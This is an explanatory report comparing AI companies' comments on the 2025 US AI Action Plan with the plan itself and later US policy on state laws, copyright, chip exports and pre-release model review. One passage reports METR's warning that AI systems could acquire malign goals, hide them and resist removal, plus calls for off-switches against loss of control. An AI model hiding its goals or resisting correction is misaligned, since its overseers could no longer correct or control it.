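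The companies also wanted the government to buy more AI. Anthropic proposed finding every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and adding AI to it. OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It suggested a faster route for companies that meet criteria such as being incorporated in the US and having their own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would easily meet both criteria, but a small company that builds software on another company's model would fail the second.

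Google agreed that approvals were too slow but was more worried about being shut out by "legacy vendors". It wanted agencies to use several suppliers and to be able to move their data between them. It also opposed special purchasing requirements for products just because they contain AI. Anthropic wanted to use purchasing requirements to make AI companies improve their security, so the two would probably have disagreed about the details of any new policy.

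### The risk they left out

Nearly all the dangers in these submissions involve people who misuse AI, steal it or gain an advantage from it. Many AI safety researchers also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue unintended goals and people cannot correct them or shut them down.

In a comment on Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the company had covered misuse and China but not accidents. The reader compared AI to a car that should have seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's proposals thoughtful but described them as a "least you can do" agenda that pushed aside existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

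Anthropic came close to the subject once, when it asked for a study of security measures to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that can act on their own. But this request is the last item in a list about theft and espionage, so an official could easily have read it as another measure against them.

OpenAI got harsher criticism. The newsletter Transformer argued that nobody could tell from the submission that OpenAI's leaders expected the technology to be extremely disruptive and dangerous. It contrasted Altman's earlier warning that AI could mean "lights out for everybody" with an interview in which Lehane said the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company was writing for the White House and had to work out what it would be receptive to. Roon also pointed out that the submission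 mentions chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The companies were writing to an administration unfriendly to safety concerns. Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* also treated the submissions as political documents, not full accounts of what the companies believed. It suggested that OpenAI's submission might be closer to what the company had been telling officials in private all along.

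Other groups raised loss of control with the same officials. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, warned in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI systems could plausibly end up with malign goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long studied the dangers of very advanced AI, argued in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI poses existential risks to humanity and that America should coordinate with China on governing it. MIRI added that its recommendations would be worthwhile whatever officials thought of the risk of extinction.

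The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with these risks, plainly wrote its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* with Trump in mind. It called for mandatory off-switches to protect "the presidency from loss of control" and for AI systems free of ideological agendas. So a submission could be written for this White House and still raise loss of control. The companies had more to lose than the nonprofits, though, because they wanted contracts and permits from the same government.

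## Did the companies' requests shape the plan?

In the plan it published on 23 July 2025, the White House gave the companies most of what they wanted on permits, something weaker than preemption of state laws, and nothing on copyright. The 28-page plan covers domestic innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of it consists of short instructions to named agencies, so it is fairly easy to compare with the submissions.

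### What the plan contains

The table uses the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

| Subject | What companies wanted | What the plan recommends |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preemption | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds |
| Copyright | Official support for fair use | Nothing |
| Testing | Voluntary tests (OpenAI, Google); required tests if evidence showed critical risks (Anthropic) | Government evaluates frontier models "in partnership with" developers |
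| Chip exports | Tighter controls (Anthropic); more countries able to buy (OpenAI) | Stricter enforcement, plus packages of American technology for allies |
| Open-weight models | No export controls (Meta) | Encouragement, with release left to the developer |
| Energy | Faster permits, federal land | Both |
| Government contracts | Quicker approval, a choice of suppliers | A shared catalogue of models, but only from developers whose systems are free of "ideological bias" |

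The plan uses federal funding to influence state AI laws. For example, if a state that requires bias checks on medical software applied for a federal grant to put AI in its hospitals, the agency could reduce the grant if it decided that the checks would make the money less effective. Companies would still have to obey the state's law. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not define them. IAPP concluded that the administration had gone as far towards a moratorium on state laws as it could without Congress, but was unsure whether the funding instruction would apply to any existing programme.

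In his speech launching the plan, Trump argued against applying copyright to AI training, as Mowshowitz reports in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. His view favored OpenAI, but the plan did not tell any agency to act on it. OpenAI did better on its request for government data, since the plan calls for large scientific datasets and an online portal to restricted federal data.

Some of the closest matches concern security. Anthropic asked for new security standards for computing clusters, and the plan calls for them, though only for data centres that handle military and intelligence work. Anthropic also wanted more intelligence on foreign AI projects, which the plan includes. OpenAI suggested testing foreign models for back doors, and the plan assigns this testing to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Anthropic also requested new Census questions, but the plan instead calls for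 statisticians to study AI's effect on jobs with data they already collect.

The plan proposes using location features in chips to detect smuggling, increasing checks on buyers in risky countries, and placing new controls on components of chipmaking machines. It doesn't mention the H20 or propose new national caps to replace the diffusion rule.

The plan's energy section would exempt many data centres from a full environmental review. It leaves out Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts and the tax credits OpenAI requested. Mowshowitz complained that the section offered more on connecting existing power stations than on building new ones, and that it ignored solar and wind.

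### The rules on "woke AI"

The plan's most noticeable addition is a demand that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". IAPP found that only a few organisations had made this a priority. The Future of Life Institute was one that had raised it.

Trump signed an order on the same day to put the demand into effect. It requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not promote. Google had opposed special purchasing requirements for AI, so on this point the administration went against its request. The burden may be light, because according to Mowshowitz a developer could meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before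 a user types anything.

There is also some unusually direct evidence that an outsider influenced the order. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who did not represent an AI company, wrote that he had given "some minor input" on how to define "woke AI". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that when people asked him how to define "woke", he told them Rufo was the only person to call.

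### Two studies of the comments and the plan

IAPP compared the plan with the comments from about 755 organisations. It sorted the plan's recommendations into those that followed a major trend in the comments and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. The first group covered AI education, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. Besides the "woke AI" rules, IAPP listed several areas where the plan went further than the comments, including export controls, chip manufacturing and the military's use of AI. It also found that the plan left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

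The comparison is useful but rough. IAPP did not publish how many organisations supported each idea, and the 755 it covered include universities, nonprofits and state governments as well as companies. "Cooperation between government and business" is also so broad that almost any plan would have matched it.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses topic modelling to compare the submissions with the plan. In this method, software finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "chip", "export" and "China", and treats each group as a topic. The researchers compared the topics that individuals, academics and the private sector discussed with those in the plan, and also counted how often terms appeared. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while the other groups concentrated on developing it. The researchers concluded that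 the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

Topic modelling identifies the subjects people wrote about, but it is a poor guide to the policies they wanted. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales and OpenAI wanted more countries to be able to buy chips, yet both would score highly on a topic about exports. Most individuals wrote about copyright and the plan ignores it, so a comparison of topics makes the plan look remote from the public. But in leaving copyright out, the White House also declined to give OpenAI, Google and Meta the support they had requested.

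### Why a match is not proof

The administration had chosen its direction before it asked for comments. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and had also issued orders on AI. A proposal for faster permits could therefore appear in both a company's submission and the plan even if no official had read the submission.

Research on other regulations also gives some reason for caution about crediting the companies' requests for the plan's contents. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can suit an interest group even if the group hasn't captured the regulator. They also cite computer-based studies that found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the content of final rules. But other work they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

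Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments about AI policy and found that businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. For comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The study tested part of the theory that companies influence officials by overwhelming them with technical evidence. The researchers pointed out that companies can also reach policymakers through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

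If the companies' requests shaped any part of the plan, it was probably the part on testing frontier models. In March, Platformer had described the AI Safety Institute as being gutted. By July, the administration had renamed it and given it a leading role in testing models for national security risks and a part in research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Anthropic had asked officials to preserve the institute, and OpenAI had suggested reworking it. The plan departed from what officials seemed to be doing before the comments arrived, but they may have changed course because of their own worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nonprofits had also raised similar dangers.

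### What officials have revealed

Dean Ball, a policy adviser at OSTP, led the drafting. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* reports that he joined in mid-April, about a month after comments closed, and left in August, so he had all the submissions available from his first day. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter, Ball thanked the thousands of groups and individuals who had commented and called their input "essential". This is the most direct statement from anyone who wrote the plan that the comments mattered, but Ball did not single out the companies or tie a comment to a passage. It is also weak evidence of influence, because a departing official would probably thank the public out of politeness anyway.

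Some government officials also had ties to the industry. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who ran OSTP, had been an executive at the AI company Scale AI. These officials may already have shared the industry's views before reading any submissions. That makes it harder to attribute the plan to the submissions, although it supports the broader argument that industry had influence.

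Lobbying disclosures don't show whether the companies' requests shaped the plan. Federal law requires lobbyists to report the issues they worked on and the agencies they contacted, but not which officials they met or what they asked for. To trace a sentence in the plan to a company, a researcher would need drafts, emails or a detailed account from someone involved.

### Was it a wish list?

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the plan on LinkedIn as a source of growth and opportunity. In July 2025, a coalition of labour, consumer and environmental groups issued a rival People's AI Action Plan, arguing that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules.

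The critics are right about the plan's general direction. It calls for officials to identify regulations to remove and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements for anything that unduly burdens AI. IAPP found that even organisations keen on rapid development saw a need for some safeguards, but the plan contains very few. It includes nothing comparable to the enforceable bias audits that some people had requested, and it calls for NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

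However, "wish list" is too strong a description of the submissions. Meta did not get the declaration of fair use it requested, and neither OpenAI nor Google got preemption. The plan could not have enacted preemption, but it could have endorsed it.

Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophic risks from AI and had attacked OpenAI's submission in March, thought the plan was far better than he expected. He praised its proposals on testing, biosecurity and export enforcement, and objected mainly that many of them lacked force. He also noted that the plan never mentions artificial general intelligence or the possibility of losing control of AI. His approval doesn't rule out industry influence, because Anthropic and other companies had asked for some of the measures he praised.

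Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and listed energy, federal use of AI and safety testing among the areas of agreement. It regretted that the plan did not require developers to report publicly on their safety tests. It also opposed the administration's decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

### State laws, copyright and chips since the plan

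Before the plan appeared, Congress had rejected the broadest version of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans had put it into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic had called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument". Trump still called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" at the plan's launch, but an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 he signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws. It recommended that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers for crimes other people commit with their models. These proposals are much closer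 than the plan was to what Andreessen Horowitz and Google had requested a year earlier.

The companies made more progress on fair use in court. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in lawsuits brought by authors. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs might often win. Neither ruling binds other judges. In its March 2026 framework, the White House said that training does not infringe copyright but that it wanted the courts to decide. This met at least half of OpenAI's request that officials defend its reading of the law.

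The government adopted a restriction on chip sales to China that Anthropic had suggested, then dropped it within months. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, and in April the Commerce Department required a licence to sell it to China. The administration reversed course in July, and Nvidia announced the change days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump. Anthropic objected that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data, which limits how fast it can run a model. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Huang's meeting with Trump days before the July announcement is better evidence of influence than similar wording in a submission, though it doesn't show why Trump changed his mind.

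### Government access before release

The largest change concerned model testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to review frontier models before their release. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, connect it to reports that new models could find and exploit security flaws on a large scale. The administration had withdrawn an earlier version when technology leaders were already at the White House to watch the signing. A draft described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) would have had developers share models at least 90 days before release. The final order provides for up to 30 days, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The shorter period suits developers, but the two texts don't show who argued for it.

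The framework is officially voluntary, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. The legal basis was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's officials had rescinded it.

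In 2025 OpenAI offered the government access to its models through a "purely voluntary" partnership, in exchange for relief from state laws. It later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

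Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball rejoined after leaving OSTP, reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), as does the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The description seems fair, because a developer that has seen the government pull a competitor's models can hardly treat a request for access as optional.

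The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it private. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. Limits on sharing would matter to Google's proposal that other countries accept tests by a company's home government, since regulators abroad may not trust results they cannot check. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information. The administration was still refusing to release it in early November.

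Companies helped shape this policy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff joined meetings on the framework, where participants discussed open-source models. Yet many in the industry disliked the outcome. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach but now faced government vetting, and says some were nostalgic for Biden-style regulation.

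Anthropic's position was the most awkward, because it had been open to mandatory tests. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein contrasted that proposal with what Anthropic received, a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts.
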